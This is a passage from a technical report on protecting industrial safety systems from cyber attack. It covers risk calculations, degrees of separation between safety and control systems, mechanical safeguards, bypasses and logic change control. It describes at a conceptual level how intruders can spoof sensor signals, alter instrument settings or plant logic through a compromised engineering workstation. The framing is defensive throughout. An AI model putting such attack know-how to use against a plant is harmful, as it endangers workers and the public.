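| Direct attack (s) | Pivot step (p) | Share of the tolerable frequency used by attacks | Required risk reduction factor | SIL |
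|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Ignored | None | 113 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | None | 117 | 2 |
| 0.003 | 0.0426 | 77% | 500 | 2 |
| 0.004 | 0.03 | 82% | 650 | 2 |
| 0.004 | 0.0426 | 92% | About 1,400 | 3 |
| 0.005 | 0.0426 | 106% | None is enough | – |

The 650 comes from the next step of the method. After the first design, engineers reassess its security and repeat the calculation with the new values. In the example, the researchers assume that reassessing a design with a risk reduction factor of 600 gives s = 0.004 and p = 0.03. That design misses the requirement, so they assume a revised design with a factor of 650.

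The last two rows apply the same formula to slightly worse values. Raising the probability of a successful direct attack from 0.3% to 0.5% changes the requirement from an ordinary SIL 2 function to one that nobody can build. Tantawy and colleagues consider this sensitivity acceptable when the probabilities are small, since each SIL covers a factor of ten, but only if the error in the probabilities is around 0.001. They advise designers to stay well away from the limit, where a change of 0.001 in s can change the requirement by 80% or more.

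The assumption about the operator has an even larger effect. The study assumes that an operator prevents nine out of ten overfills, whether they begin with an attack or an ordinary fault. This is hard to defend for attacks if the attacker also controls the displays. If the operator is given no credit for preventing overfills that begin with an attack, and everything else stays at the design point, the required risk reduction factor rises from 500 to about 30,000, which is SIL 4.

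The study also probably overstates how often an ordinary cause of an accident, such as a misaligned valve, occurs while an intruder happens to have compromised the safety system. These coincidences make up about 97% of the accidents in A at the design point. Their probability depends on the fraction of time for which the safety system is compromised, but the method uses attack trees, which break an attack into steps and estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds. If attempts are rare and someone eventually discovers the intruders, the fraction of time is much smaller than the chance of success. But the study understates the deliberate overfill because of the credit it gives the operator.

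None of this undermines the structure of the method. A link between the systems does create joint failures, and beyond a certain limit better hardware does not help. But the figure of 500 comes from a case study that the researchers describe as an illustration, so no plant should copy it.

### Whether anyone can estimate the probability of an attack

A plant can count how many shutoff valves stick in a year, but it has no comparable count of intruders. For the control system, Tantawy and colleagues assigned mostly round probabilities, such as 0.1 or 0.5, to the steps of an attack, based on their own penetration tests and a public database of software flaws. They acknowledge that such a database does not reflect the circumstances of a particular organisation, and that researchers still dispute how to assess these probabilities.

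They also need the yearly number of attacks. For insiders, they suggest starting from how many employees can reach each part of the network and how long those employees work. They concede that nobody can accurately estimate the rate of outside attacks, because it changes over time and depends on how well known the company is and on conditions in its country. Engineers who are reluctant to choose one figure can at least try several and see how much the required protection changes.

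Jens Braband, a railway safety specialist at Siemens, rejects the whole approach in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017). He argues that targeted attacks do not occur at random, and that past statistics can become worthless on the day somebody discovers a new flaw. He calls it a fallacy to give IT security a risk reduction factor, as safety engineers do for hardware. Subjective estimates may be good enough for a business decision, but a safety authority has to accept the result when lives are at stake.

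The best example in Braband (2016), *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, is a draft of IEC 62443-3-2, the standard for assessing risk in control networks. The draft scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplied the two scores, divided the product by a "tolerable" risk of 4 and turned the result into a security level. A product of 8 gave level 1, and a product of 9 gave level 2. But the original scores only put categories in order. Braband remarks that if the categories had letters instead of numbers, nobody would know what B times C meant. He shows that in scoring schemes of this kind, two scenarios with the same product can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand. He calls such scoring "pseudo-quantification". The draft later failed its vote, and the committee had to start again.

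This objection is decisive against multiplying scores but weaker against Cyber LOPA, which multiplies real probabilities and frequencies. However, nobody knows what those values are. De Salis (2021), who helps write both IEC 61511 and IEC 62443, similarly says in *CYBER and IEC61511* that there is too little data to assess cyber attacks quantitatively, so the assessment has to be qualitative for now.

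Recent research has not solved this problem. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a tool that estimates attack probabilities from public scores of how likely attackers are to exploit a known software flaw. Those scores change as suppliers issue patches and attackers' incentives shift, so the paper offers its results only for comparing designs, not as predictions. It says that finding an accepted way to combine safety and security probabilities remains an open research challenge. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) argues against merging the two into one probability, because safety and security often need different measures.

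One way to estimate the rate of such attacks is to count past cases. Petro Rabigh is the only publicly confirmed case of intruders taking over a plant's separate safety system. If, say, 10,000 comparable plants had each run for ten years, that would be one case in 100,000 plant-years, which is low enough to ignore in the simple reactor example. However, similar intrusions elsewhere may have gone unnoticed. The average is also a poor guide to the risk at a particular plant, because attackers choose their targets and are more likely to choose a large refinery in a country with hostile neighbours.

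The case for using numbers anyway is that engineers can vary them. The guide from the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance warns that ignoring uncertainty can lead to "misleading and potentially dangerous decisions", and says that uncertainty is easier to handle in a quantitative analysis. An ordinary LOPA that leaves out attacks in effect sets their probability to zero. This is a good reason to calculate with a wide range of attack rates, but it does not justify putting one guessed rate into a safety case and reporting the PFD to two decimal places.

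### Working without an attack probability

Plants can avoid the estimate by assuming that the attack succeeds, as the Idaho method and the initial assessment under IEC 62443-3-2 do. If the attack succeeds in the overfill case, the chance of an accident is one in ten with only the float valve and one in 1,000 with the added layer. An engineer can defend both figures from experience with mechanical devices.

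*Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for working this way. It defines safety by whether a system can reach an unsafe state, and argues that this suits adversaries better than a definition based on probability. An attacker who wants the reactor to overfill will look for a way to make it happen, however unlikely that sequence of events would be by accident.

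A plant can't use this assumption alone to decide when it has enough protection. A company's tolerable frequency is a number of accidents per year, which can't be compared with a one in 1,000 chance of an accident per attack without an estimate of how often attacks occur. If a successful attack occurred every year, the reactor's accident frequency would be twenty times its target even with the added layer. Companies that use this approach need a separate rule, such as requiring at least one effective non-programmable layer against any accident that could kill several people.

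Another option is to set the security level by severity, as Marszal does. Each zone of the network takes the highest level that any of its scenarios requires. One dangerous scenario can therefore require level 4 for a whole group of controllers, and a single mechanical safeguard against that scenario may lower the requirement for all of them. This gives the plant a financial reason to look for mechanical safeguards early.

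A severity rule is quick and consistent, but a security level has no failure probability to use in a LOPA. An example in the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's guide assumes, as a nominal figure, that each extra level makes a successful attack ten times less likely. A team that used this figure to claim a risk reduction of 1,000 would be following the practice that Braband criticises.

Braband prefers to choose the level based on the attacker. He describes a German railway guideline that scores an attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4 and uses a table to convert the scores into a provisional level. Medium resources and knowledge of the specific system give level 3. The level drops by one, and never by more, if the attacker would have to come to the site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if it could do only limited harm to safety. The railway operator and the safety authority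 decide which attackers the system has to withstand.

This matches how IEC 62443 defines its levels, and it replaces a frequency nobody can know with a question people can sensibly debate. But it takes little account of the process. Two reactors facing the same attacker would get the same network requirements even if one had a float valve and the other had no equivalent. Braband accepts that critics may find the approach too focused on the attacker and adds a qualitative risk matrix as a check.

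For a process plant, it makes sense to combine these methods. Without estimating the probability of an attack, engineers can keep the ordinary LOPA for hardware, assume a successful attack to decide which layers still count, and base the network's security level on the most capable attacker they expect.

### Decisions that hold over a wide range

The simple reactor example shows how much the uncertainty matters. In the table below, the frequency of attacks that compromise both systems ranges from one in 100 years to one in 100,000 years, while the safety function's PFD stays at 0.005. The table gives the results as multiples of the tolerable frequency.

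| Attacks that take both systems | Float valve only | With the added non-programmable layer |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | 21 | 0.21 |
| Once in 1,000 years | 3 | 0.03 |
| Once in 10,000 years | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| Once in 100,000 years | 1.02 | 0.01 |

With the added layer, the reactor meets its target unless such attacks come more often than about once in 20 years. Without the layer, they would have to come less often than once in 2,000 years, even if the safety hardware were perfect. A plant that can't make a convincing case that attacks are that rare should add the layer for any hazard that could kill people. It doesn't need to know whether the true rate is once in 100 years or once in 1,000.

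A higher SIL is a poor response to attacks. In the simple example, moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 cuts accidents from ordinary causes by 90% but leaves those from attacks unchanged. De Salis argues that a technique that gets an attacker through one barrier will also work on a similar one, so a second logic solver of the same type would probably add little protection.

The case for cutting the link between the systems is also sound. In the case study, setting p to zero with everything else at the design point lowers the required risk reduction factor from 500 to about 210. The size of the reduction depends on guessed probabilities, but removing a route into the safety system cannot make a joint failure more likely, whatever the values of b and s.

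Designers should also avoid letting hardware failures use up the whole tolerable frequency. The function with a PFD of 0.005 meets its target exactly, so any attack rate above zero pushes the total above the target. Testing the function every six months leaves half the tolerable frequency for attacks, which is enough if attacks on both systems happen less often than about once in 4,000 years. This may be all the plant needs if the hazard is less serious and attackers have little reason to choose the plant.

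Other decisions depend on the attack rate. If a company believes that its plant faces such an attack once in 100,000 years, the added layer barely helps it meet the target, and the money might save more lives elsewhere. The calculation can show that the decision depends on that one belief, but not whether the belief is wrong. Managers should then have to write the belief down and defend it.

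## Separating the safety system and adding safeguards that commands cannot change

The calculations support weakening the link between the control and safety systems and adding at least one safeguard that no command can disable. Both are harder to do in a working plant than in a design, because operators and engineers use data from the safety system every day.

IEC 61511 leaves the plant much of the choice about how to separate the safety system from the control system. Unless the control system meets the standard, the safety system must be separate and independent enough to keep its integrity. Onshus, Bodsberg and colleagues (2023), in *ICT security and independence*, a study for Norway's petroleum regulator, point out that a note to this clause lets the two systems share equipment if a fault in it cannot compromise a safety function. Because the note covers only faults, equipment that passes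 this test may still give an intruder a way in.

### Degrees of separation

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) distinguishes four designs: common, integrated, interfaced and air-gapped.

In a "common" design, which few plants had in 2017, one platform runs both the control logic and the safety logic. Sensors and valves still connect to separate input and output cards. Some products have a separate processor for safety, but in others the same processor may run both programs, so an intruder who takes over the controller may reach everything, including the safety logic. Operators can see every safety reading and diagnostic message in the system they already use, and the plant needs only one set of tools and spares. But The 61508 Association warns that showing that the control and safety functions are independent may take significant extra organisational and technical measures.

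In an integrated design, the safety system has its own logic solver but shares a network with the control system. An intruder in the control system can send messages to the logic solver, and can also change its program if engineers use one workstation for both systems. Operators see everything on one display. The main ongoing work is keeping the firewall around the safety system correct as the plant changes. This design was becoming more common in 2017.

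In an interfaced design, a simple data link, typically a serial cable with a protocol that cannot pass through to other networks, joins two otherwise separate systems. Tantawy and colleagues explain that plants install the link because each system otherwise lacks the readings from sensors wired to the other. An intruder can reach only what the link exposes, but that may include requests that the logic solver accepts, such as a reset after a trip. Operators lose some diagnostic detail, and engineers have to define every shared reading twice.

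A one-way link, or data diode, is stricter. In the optical version, a light-emitting diode on the safety system's side shines on a light sensor on the other side, with no return path. Operators can still see levels, alarms and trips, but they can't reset the safety system from their normal display, so the plant needs a reset button wired to the logic solver. Engineers have to visit the site to change a setting, and protocols that need an acknowledgement don't work across the link.

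Onshus and colleagues found that many companies with data diodes also build another connection for updates and configuration, because those visits are slow and expensive. The diode still works as designed, but it no longer guarantees independence.

An air-gapped design has no data connection between the safety system and the control system. Each has its own network and workstations, often from different suppliers, and separate wires carry the few signals that both need. For example, one wire might carry a signal to the control system when the reactor trips. The operator then knows about the trip but not which sensor caused it, so a technician has to read the details at the safety system's own panel. The plant also pays for two sets of tools, spares and training.

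An intruder who controls one end of a wire can still send a false value along it. Onshus and colleagues give the example of a standard 4 to 20 milliamp current signal. Suppose the safety system should trip on low coolant flow at 8 milliamps, a quarter of the range, but gets the reading through the control system. If the control system sends 16 milliamps when the flow is low, the signal is valid and the safety system doesn't trip. A safety function therefore needs its own sensor, and the control system should be able to use its wire to the safety system to request a trip but never to prevent one.

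### The arguments for and against integration

People who favour integration mostly argue that a simpler system is easier to maintain. Ayala's *Protecting Integrated Control and Safety Systems Against Cyber Threats* lists better communication, lower engineering costs and less complexity for operators and maintenance staff. Prosak and Dornan of Rockwell Automation, which sells integrated systems, add that a common platform requires fewer tools and less specialised knowledge.

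These savings can also improve safety. With separate systems, an engineer might enter a level transmitter's range as 0 to 3 metres in one and 0 to 4 metres in the other, so the operator's display and the trip disagree. A shared database prevents this mistake. Shared diagnostics let staff notice a drifting transmitter by comparing its reading with the control system's, and a shared clock makes it easier to work out the order of events afterwards.

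Control Engineering's *Integrated control system can reduce cybersecurity risk* claims that a separated design is no more secure than a well-designed integrated one. A PROCESS Worldwide article, which includes a diagram from the supplier Emerson, similarly says that the security of the safety system itself and the way people run it matter more than the choice of layout. It also reports that NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, requires logical separation between three zones. Logical separation can consist of firewall rules and access rights, so it doesn't rule out an integrated design.

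This argument depends heavily on the plant keeping those rules in good order. HSE's *Cyber Security Trial Inspections Summary Report* gives some reason for doubt, though its findings are old. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, inspected a group of major-hazard companies between November 2017 and May 2018. None had met all the objectives in its guidance, and they were inconsistent in applying measures that an integrated design relies on, such as network access controls and device hardening. The companies had all volunteered, many because they thought they were ahead of the industry, so HSE expected other sites to be worse on average.

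The British benchmark has since become more demanding. *Moving from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2025), by HSE inspectors Evans and Buttrick, describes the change from HSE's own guidance to the international security standards. The engineering company Capula's white paper, *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), gives 1 April 2026 as the starting date for the highest-hazard sites that need enhanced security. Capula also says that many sites still treat network segregation as sufficient protection, which is a fair warning to those who argue for separation.

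Isolating the safety system leaves much less to maintain, because there is no network connection to keep secure and a firewall mistake can't expose it. The 61508 Association says that cyber risk grows with integration. It also points out that engineers change the control system much more often than the safety system, so keeping the two apart protects the safety system from unrelated changes.

The 61508 Association expects products for all four designs to have certificates under IEC 61508, but that standard deals mainly with faults, so a certificate doesn't settle whether a product can resist attacks. Safety protocols add checks to messages so that the receiver can detect accidental corruption, but Onshus and colleagues say that these protocols protect poorly against attacks.

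On balance, isolation or a true one-way link is better for any hazard that could kill people, provided the plant can afford the site visits. If a trip protects only a batch or a pump, an integrated system may be better because it leads to fewer mistakes and quicker repairs. A plant that chooses integration should at least keep a separate workstation for safety logic, which costs little and removes the easiest way to change both systems from one place.

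### Connections missing from the drawing

A plant may have separate controllers on separate networks and still have many things in common. Onshus and colleagues found that Norwegian companies generally had no systematic analysis of such dependencies. They concluded that offshore installations might meet the independence requirements, but that no documentation proved it. A review should look for at least these:

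- Workstations and configuration tools that can load logic into both systems.
- Operator displays that send resets or bypass requests to the safety system.
- Sensors and valves that serve both a control loop and a safety function.
- User accounts and login servers. One stolen administrator's account may open both systems.
- Clocks, backup servers and the software that runs several virtual computers on one machine.
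- Maintenance laptops and removable drives, which can carry malicious software across an air gap.
- Computers that configure the sensors and valves themselves.

Even a dedicated safety network needs connections for displays and for coordinating the safety and control systems during a shutdown. Onshus and colleagues say that in the worst cases, a separate network does little more than reduce traffic on the safety side.

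The computers that configure instruments are easy to overlook because they never change the logic solver's program. Modern transmitters, valve controllers and gas detectors have settings that engineers can change remotely. In 2020, the oil and gas security consortium LOGIIC had four sets of commercial products tested to see whether an attacker could misuse this capability. Tinnel and Lindqvist (2021) describe the results in *Project 12 Safety Instrumentation Final Report*.

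The testers could make instruments report false values, stop responding or lock out their owners. In the reactor, a level transmitter that always reports 60% would prevent the high-level trip even if the logic solver and its program were untouched. The testers bypassed every password and PIN on the instruments, but they never got past a physical write-protect switch. Only 33% of the sampled devices had one. The sample was small and the products date from 2020 or earlier, so that percentage may not hold across the industry. The difference between switches and passwords is much more convincing because it was consistent in every test.

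Tinnel and Lindqvist also compared connecting the configuration computer through the safety system with connecting it through a multiplexer, a device that gathers signals from many instruments and bypasses the logic solver. The multiplexer gave almost no protection. The safety system could block many harmful changes, but only if the plant had switched on the system's protective features, and no product blocked all of them without also hiding useful status information. Removing a link to the logic solver can therefore leave the instruments less protected if the traffic then reaches them by an unguarded route.

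Plants can respond to this cheaply by setting the hardware switch on every instrument that has one, unlocking it only for maintenance, and choosing models with a switch when they replace safety instruments. If a site has to keep its multiplexer, Tinnel and Lindqvist advise keeping the configuration computer off the process network.

### Safeguards that take no commands

Non-programmable safeguards still work after an intruder has taken both systems, but each covers only a narrow range of accidents.

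A relief valve can keep a vessel from bursting, whatever caused the pressure to rise, but it does little against other hazards. It can also fail if deposits or corrosion make it stick shut, or if a technician forgets to reopen a hand valve beneath it. Some designs use compressed air to help hold the valve shut until a control unit releases it, so engineers should check that their valve can open on pressure alone.

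A mechanical overspeed trip protects a turbine from flying apart. A spring holds a weighted bolt inside the shaft. The outward force on the bolt is mrω², where m is its mass, r is its distance from the shaft's centre and ω is the shaft's angular speed. Engineers can set the spring so that at 10% overspeed the bolt moves out and hits a lever, which lets the steam valve close. The trip can fail if dirt jams the bolt or deposits jam the valve. Many newer turbines have electronic overspeed protection instead, which engineers should assume is programmable until they have checked. Electric motors on variable-speed drives often have no mechanical limit on their speed.

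A hardwired level switch is usually a float that opens an electrical contact. If the contact is in the circuit that powers a pump or holds a feed valve open, a high level cuts the power directly. The switch can fail to do this if the float sticks, the contact welds shut, or a technician leaves a temporary wire across the contact after a test. The most common design mistake is to connect the switch to a PLC input. The PLC's program then determines whether a high level has any effect, even though the switch looks like an independent device.

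A restriction orifice is a metal plate with a hole in it, bolted into a pipe. For a liquid, the flow through it is approximately

Q = CA√(2Δp/ρ),

where C is a constant for the plate, A is the area of the hole, Δp is the pressure drop and ρ is the liquid's density. Doubling the pressure drop raises the flow by only 41%, so a pump at full speed can't push much more through. An orifice limits how fast something happens but doesn't stop it, and a vessel with a small inlet still overflows eventually. Erosion can widen the hole, and maintenance staff can refit the wrong plate or leave it out.

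Mechanical stops limit how far a valve can travel. A steel collar on a coolant valve's stem might keep the valve at least 20% open, whatever signal it receives. The collar can slip or be adjusted, and it also prevents operators from closing the valve fully when they have a good reason to. Many modern valve controllers also have travel limits in their settings, but an intruder who can configure the controller can remove them.

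A time-delay relay keeps a circuit open for a fixed period. It can stop someone from repeatedly restarting a large motor until its windings overheat, or from lighting a burner before fresh air has cleared the unburned gas. Its contact can weld shut, its timer can drift, and plant staff may replace it with a small programmable relay without noticing the difference. The delay also holds up an operator who urgently needs to restart a cooling pump. In the Aurora test, a delay might have limited the number of shocks, but it wouldn't have ensured that the generator was in step when the breaker closed.

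For some hazards, engineers have no simple mechanical safeguard. Closing a breaker safely requires an electrical relay that compares two voltage waves. The relay protects the generator only if an intruder can't change its settings. Small changes in speed or temperature may slowly damage equipment without ever crossing a limit that a spring could detect. If a water plant adds too much of a treatment chemical, pressures and levels still look normal. The plant can limit the dose by using a small pump and a small tank that staff refill by hand, but this reduces the hazard without detecting an overdose.

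### When the relief valve is too small

Suppose three gas lines feed a vessel, and each can deliver 2 kilograms a second if its valve sticks open. If engineers size the relief valve for one such fault at a time, it has to vent 2 kilograms a second, and the plant might buy one that vents 2.5. If all three supply valves open together while the outlet is shut, gas flows in at 6 kilograms a second.

The relief valve passes more gas as the pressure rises, roughly in proportion to the absolute pressure. To vent 6 kilograms a second, it would need 6/2.5 = 2.4 times the pressure the plant sized it for. The vessel could burst well before that, unless the supply lines run out of pressure first.

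Either a bigger relief valve or an orifice in each line would solve this. If each orifice limits its line to 0.8 kilograms a second, the total is 2.4 and the existing valve is just large enough. At the same pressures, each orifice must have 40% of the original flow area, or about 63% of the diameter. The drawback is that no line can deliver more than 0.8, even when production requires more.

Relief valves are easier to size for gas alone. A boiling or foaming reaction can send a mixture of liquid and vapour up the relief line, which may need a much larger opening. Several relief valves may also discharge into one pipe that leads to a flare, where the gas burns. If an attack makes many of them open together, pressure builds up in that pipe and each valve may vent less than its rated flow.

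A mechanical relief valve may still depend on a computer to provide enough protection. Some plants install a smaller relief valve or flare because a safety function is supposed to cut off the source of pressure first, so the valve or flare is large enough only if that function works. Before engineers count on a relief valve to protect against an attack, they should find the sizing calculation and check which valves, pumps and trips must work for it to be valid.

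### When the trip does the damage

Many safety functions trip when they lose power or a signal, so an intruder can often cause a false trip more easily than prevent a real one. In the overfill example, a false trip only interrupts production. But some processes are dangerous to stop suddenly, and an intruder can cause an accident in them by tripping the safety system. Onshus and colleagues note that shutdowns and start-ups carry risks even when the safety function hasn't failed.

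Water in a long pipe is a simple example. When a valve at the end closes quickly, the moving water has to stop, and the pressure rises by

Δp = ρaΔv,

where ρ is the water's density, a is the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and Δv is the change in the water's speed. With a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, a wave speed of 1,200 metres a second and water moving at 2 metres a second, the rise is 2.4 million pascals, or 24 bar. That may be several times the normal pressure in a water main.

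The full rise occurs if the valve closes before the wave has travelled to the other end of the pipe and back. In a 12-kilometre pipe, this takes 2 × 12,000/1,200 = 20 seconds. A valve that closes considerably more slowly causes a smaller surge. Engineers can ensure slow closure by fitting a narrow fixed opening in the actuator's air line, so that air escapes slowly however suddenly the trip occurs. But a slow valve lets more liquid through. If the flow falls steadily over 60 seconds, the tank receives as much as it would in 30 seconds at full flow, so the trip level must be low enough to leave room for it.

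Other processes, like the German blast furnace, need some equipment to keep running after a trip. Some molten plastics set solid in their pipes if the heating stops. A trip in one unit can also endanger another. If a boiler shuts down, every unit that relies on its steam has to cope without it at the same time.

Repeated false trips can crack thick metal parts by heating and cooling them again and again. If the trips also lead staff to bypass the safety function, an intruder who causes them has removed the protection without changing its logic.

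The hazard study's row for the safety system should therefore cover all its functions tripping together for no reason. Where the result would be serious, engineers can require two of three sensors to agree, but this doesn't help against someone who controls the logic solver. They can also make accidental trips less likely by designing the function to trip only when it receives power. Some fire-extinguishing systems work this way because a false release could harm people. A broken wire can then disable the function, so the circuit needs constant checking. Making the stopped state safe, with cooling that continues without any computer, is better than either change.

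### Protection for the reactor

A runaway reaction could kill ten or more people, which justifies strongly separating the reactor's safety system. The system's logic solver should have its own sensors and workstation, a one-way link to the operators' displays, and a reset button at the panel. Technicians should lock the hardware switch on each transmitter. Operators would keep nearly all the information they have now, but engineers would have to come to the site to change a trip limit.

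For the overfill, the plant can wire a float switch into the circuit that powers the pilot valve on the feed line. Either the logic solver or the float switch can then cut the current and close the shutoff valve. The logic solver can't override the float switch, because both contacts have to be closed for current to flow. However, both protections depend on the same shutoff valve, so both fail if it rusts open. A second shutoff valve removes that weakness and is probably worth the cost, given how many people an overfill could kill.

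Overheating is harder to prevent because the relief valve is too small for a runaway reaction. A mechanical stop can keep the coolant valve from closing fully, and an orifice can limit the feed to what the remaining coolant flow can cool. If each kilogram of reactant releases 400 kilojoules and the jacket removes at least 120 kilowatts with the valve at its stop, the orifice must limit the feed to 120/400 = 0.3 kilograms a second. If production requires 0.5 kilograms a second, the stop must allow enough coolant to remove 200 kilowatts.

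This balance works only if the reactant reacts about as fast as it arrives. If the mixture is too cold, unreacted material builds up and can release its heat after the feed has stopped. The reactor therefore also needs a temperature switch made from analogue parts, like the second trip in Marszal's example. At a fixed temperature, the switch should close the feed and open a separate line that supplies coolant by gravity from a raised tank. That temperature has to be low enough for the extra coolant to stop the reaction, and a chemist has to determine it by testing the actual mixture.

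| Harmful event | Safeguard that takes no commands | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feed valve held open | Float switch that cuts power to the shutoff valves | Float sticks, or a wire left after a test bypasses it |
| Coolant valve driven shut | Mechanical stop on the valve | Coolant pump stops, or someone shuts a hand valve |
| Feed faster than the cooling can handle | Restriction orifice | Unreacted material builds up in a cold vessel |
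| Temperature rises for any other reason | Analogue switch that stops the feed and opens the gravity-fed coolant | Switch fails, tank is empty, or the reaction is too far advanced |
| False trip of the whole reactor | Coolant valve that springs open without power | Stirrer stops and the mixture heats unevenly |

The last row affects how engineers wire the trip. The logic solver should be able to close the feed but have no connection to the stirrer or the coolant pump, so that a false trip can't stop them. A power cut would still stop the stirrer, so the plant needs either a mixture that stays safe without stirring or backup power for the stirrer.

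Even with these safeguards, the reactor depends on people to keep the raised tank full, lift the float to test it, and refit the right orifice plate after cleaning. These devices don't report their own faults, so operators in the control room can't tell whether the tank is empty unless the plant adds a gauge.

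## Controlling changes to logic and responding when readings may be false

Like non-programmable safeguards, the program in the logic solver needs people to maintain it. Engineers occasionally have to change it, and the controller, which is normally locked, must stay unlocked while they work.

A harmful change can be hard to notice. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory that several US agencies published on 7 April and updated on 22 July, describes one victim whose PLC kept doing its ordinary work after attackers modified its program. They added logic that overrode the instructions for keeping the process within safe limits. They also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without any warning to the operators.

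The advisory covers ordinary internet-connected PLCs, and the harm it reports is disruption and financial loss. But it suggests altered logic can survive for a long time. In a similar campaign that began in November 2023, attackers compromised at least 75 devices and replaced the logic on some of them. The agencies say people are still finding that malicious logic.

### One change from request to lock

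Suppose a new recipe produces foam, and an engineer wants to lower the reactor's high-level trip from 85% to 80% to leave room for it. Only one number changes, but staff at a careful plant still follow eight steps to make the change.

1. The engineer writes a request with the old limit, the new limit and the reason. The usual failure is that nobody writes one, because a technician changes a limit at night to stop false trips. This shows up later as a difference between the running logic and the approved copy that no document explains.
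2. Several people review the effects. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) recommends separate engineering, safety, operational and maintenance reviews. Reviewers who look only at the new number may miss that the high-level alarm is also set at 80%. Operators would then get the alarm and the trip together, so the alarm has to move down as well.
3. A manager who did not write the change approves it. If the approval covers only a description, the engineer may load a different file by mistake. The manager should therefore record the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the file does. A mismatch reveals the mistake before loading.
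4. An operator signs out the key and turns the controller's switch to the program position. The common fault, as at Petro Rabigh, is that the switch stays there. The controller then raises a program-mode alarm, and operators should respond at once if no approved change is in progress.
5. The engineer saves the program already in the controller, checks it against the last approved copy, and loads the new one. If the two already differ, somebody has changed the logic and the work should stop. An engineer who starts from an outdated file will undo later changes, which appear as extra differences in the next step.
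6. A second person reads the program back from the controller and compares it with the approved file. Only the trip limit should differ from the previous version. The July update to the FBI advisory recommends using the manufacturer's checking tools as well as comparing by eye. It also tells engineers to check reusable modules, which they write once and use in many places. A change inside one of these can affect several functions while the main program looks the same.
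7. Technicians raise the level, or apply an equivalent signal at the sensor, and watch the valve close at 80%. A tempting shortcut is to type a false level into the logic solver, which leaves the sensor and wiring untested. If the technician forgets to remove the typed value, the function can no longer respond to the real level. The logic solver's list of forced values shows this, if anyone looks.
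8. The operator turns the switch to run and returns the key. The FBI advisory warns engineers to check the program first, because the run position locks in whatever the controller holds. If somebody skips this step, the key is missing from its cabinet and the program-mode alarm stays on.

If the tests will take hours, it is better to lock the controller after the comparison and unlock it only if a test fails. CISA also recommends a full backup immediately before and after every change.

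This process is slow, and CISA says changes to industrial equipment nearly always take longer than updates to office computers. It also calls emergency access "non-negotiable", because a locked-out operator may not be able to prevent an accident. It suggests documented procedures and, where necessary, emergency accounts that expire quickly and leave a detailed record. That exception makes sense for a control system, but a plant should rarely need it for safety logic, since it can usually leave the equipment shut down overnight while people review the change. A plant that lets an AI agent issue commands should put new versions of the agent's model through a similar change process.

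### Bypasses

Before technicians replace the reactor's safety level sensor, they have to bypass the overfill function, or the missing signal will trip the reactor. A bypass doesn't change the logic, but it removes protection, so it needs the same controls as a logic change.

A bypass request states which function will be bypassed and why. Engineers review the request and decide how to protect the vessel during the bypass. For example, a technician with a radio could watch the level in a sight glass, a transparent tube on the side of the vessel, and close a hand valve if the level rises. The approval includes a time limit. An operator then turns a panel switch that allows only one bypass at a time. After the repair, technicians remove the bypass and test the function.

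A time limit matters because every hour of bypass adds to the overfill function's PFD of 0.005. Eight hours of bypass in a year add 8/8,760 = 0.0009, which is tolerable. If somebody forgets the bypass for a week, it adds 168/8,760 = 0.019. That raises the year's total to 0.024 and drops the function from SIL 2 to SIL 1, even though no part has failed.

When a bypass reaches its time limit, the logic solver can either end it or sound an alarm. Ending the bypass restores the protection but trips the reactor if the sensor is still disconnected. A trip is acceptable for a feed valve, but not for a process that is dangerous to stop suddenly. In such a process, an alarm should sound before the limit, and a named supervisor should have to renew or end the bypass.

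The alarm should also light a lamp wired to the logic solver, because an intruder who controls the operators' display could hide a message there. Neither the lamp nor the display will reveal a wire that a technician has left across a contact, since the logic solver doesn't detect it. Numbering the wires and counting them at the end of the job is a crude but effective way to find any left behind. Operators should review all active bypasses at every shift change. If the same function keeps appearing in these reviews, the plant probably has a bad sensor or a badly chosen trip limit.

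### What each lock stops

Four controls protect the logic between approved changes, and each stops a different kind of interference.

| Control | What it stops or reveals | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Key switch in the run position | New logic sent over the network | Often new setpoints, and anything loaded while the switch is in program |
| Signed logic, which the controller accepts only with a valid digital signature | Files altered after signing, or sent from a computer without the signing key | A harmful file signed with the right key |
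| Individual accounts | Use of a shared or former employee's password, and changes nobody can trace | A stolen account, or a session that someone left open |
| Comparison with a stored copy | Changes that have already happened | A harmful change that is also in the stored copy |

A physical switch is the strongest of these against a remote intruder, who cannot turn it. For controllers without one, the FBI advisory recommends enabling programming protection in the configuration software. This helps, but an intruder with the right password may be able to disable it.

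CISA considers signatures more useful than encryption in most control networks. An expired certificate need not halt production if the messages remain readable, and encryption can add delays that some equipment cannot tolerate. CISA also accepts that operators often share an account, and suggests keeping its password in a digital vault that changes it regularly.

None of these four safeguards helps if an intruder controls the approved engineering workstation. Suppose the engineer loads the new trip limit from that computer, and malware on it adds a second change. The operator has already turned the key to the program position, and the signature is valid because the workstation holds the signing key. The record shows the engineer's own account, and the comparison tool runs on the same computer, so the malware can make it display a match. The intruder's logic is then locked into the controller,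 even though the plant followed every rule.

The most practical remedy is a second computer that only reads programs back and compares them with the approved copies. It should never join the plant network, and someone other than the engineer should be responsible for it and the copies. The signing key can also be kept on a separate device, whose holder checks the differences before signing. Both measures force an intruder to compromise two computers that have little in common. They still depend on the controller returning an accurate copy of its program, which it might not do if there is malware in its memory. Testing each function would reveal a trip that no longer works, but not hidden logic that stays inactive until a later date.

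US standards writers have begun to pay more attention to these computers. The draft fourth revision of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, announced on 21 September 2026, includes guidelines on protecting system management functions, which probably cover engineering workstations. It also expands the parts on tracking equipment and monitoring networks. Comments are due by 30 November 2026. Plants should probably not rewrite their procedures around the draft, since its details may change.

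### Checking readings against the physical process

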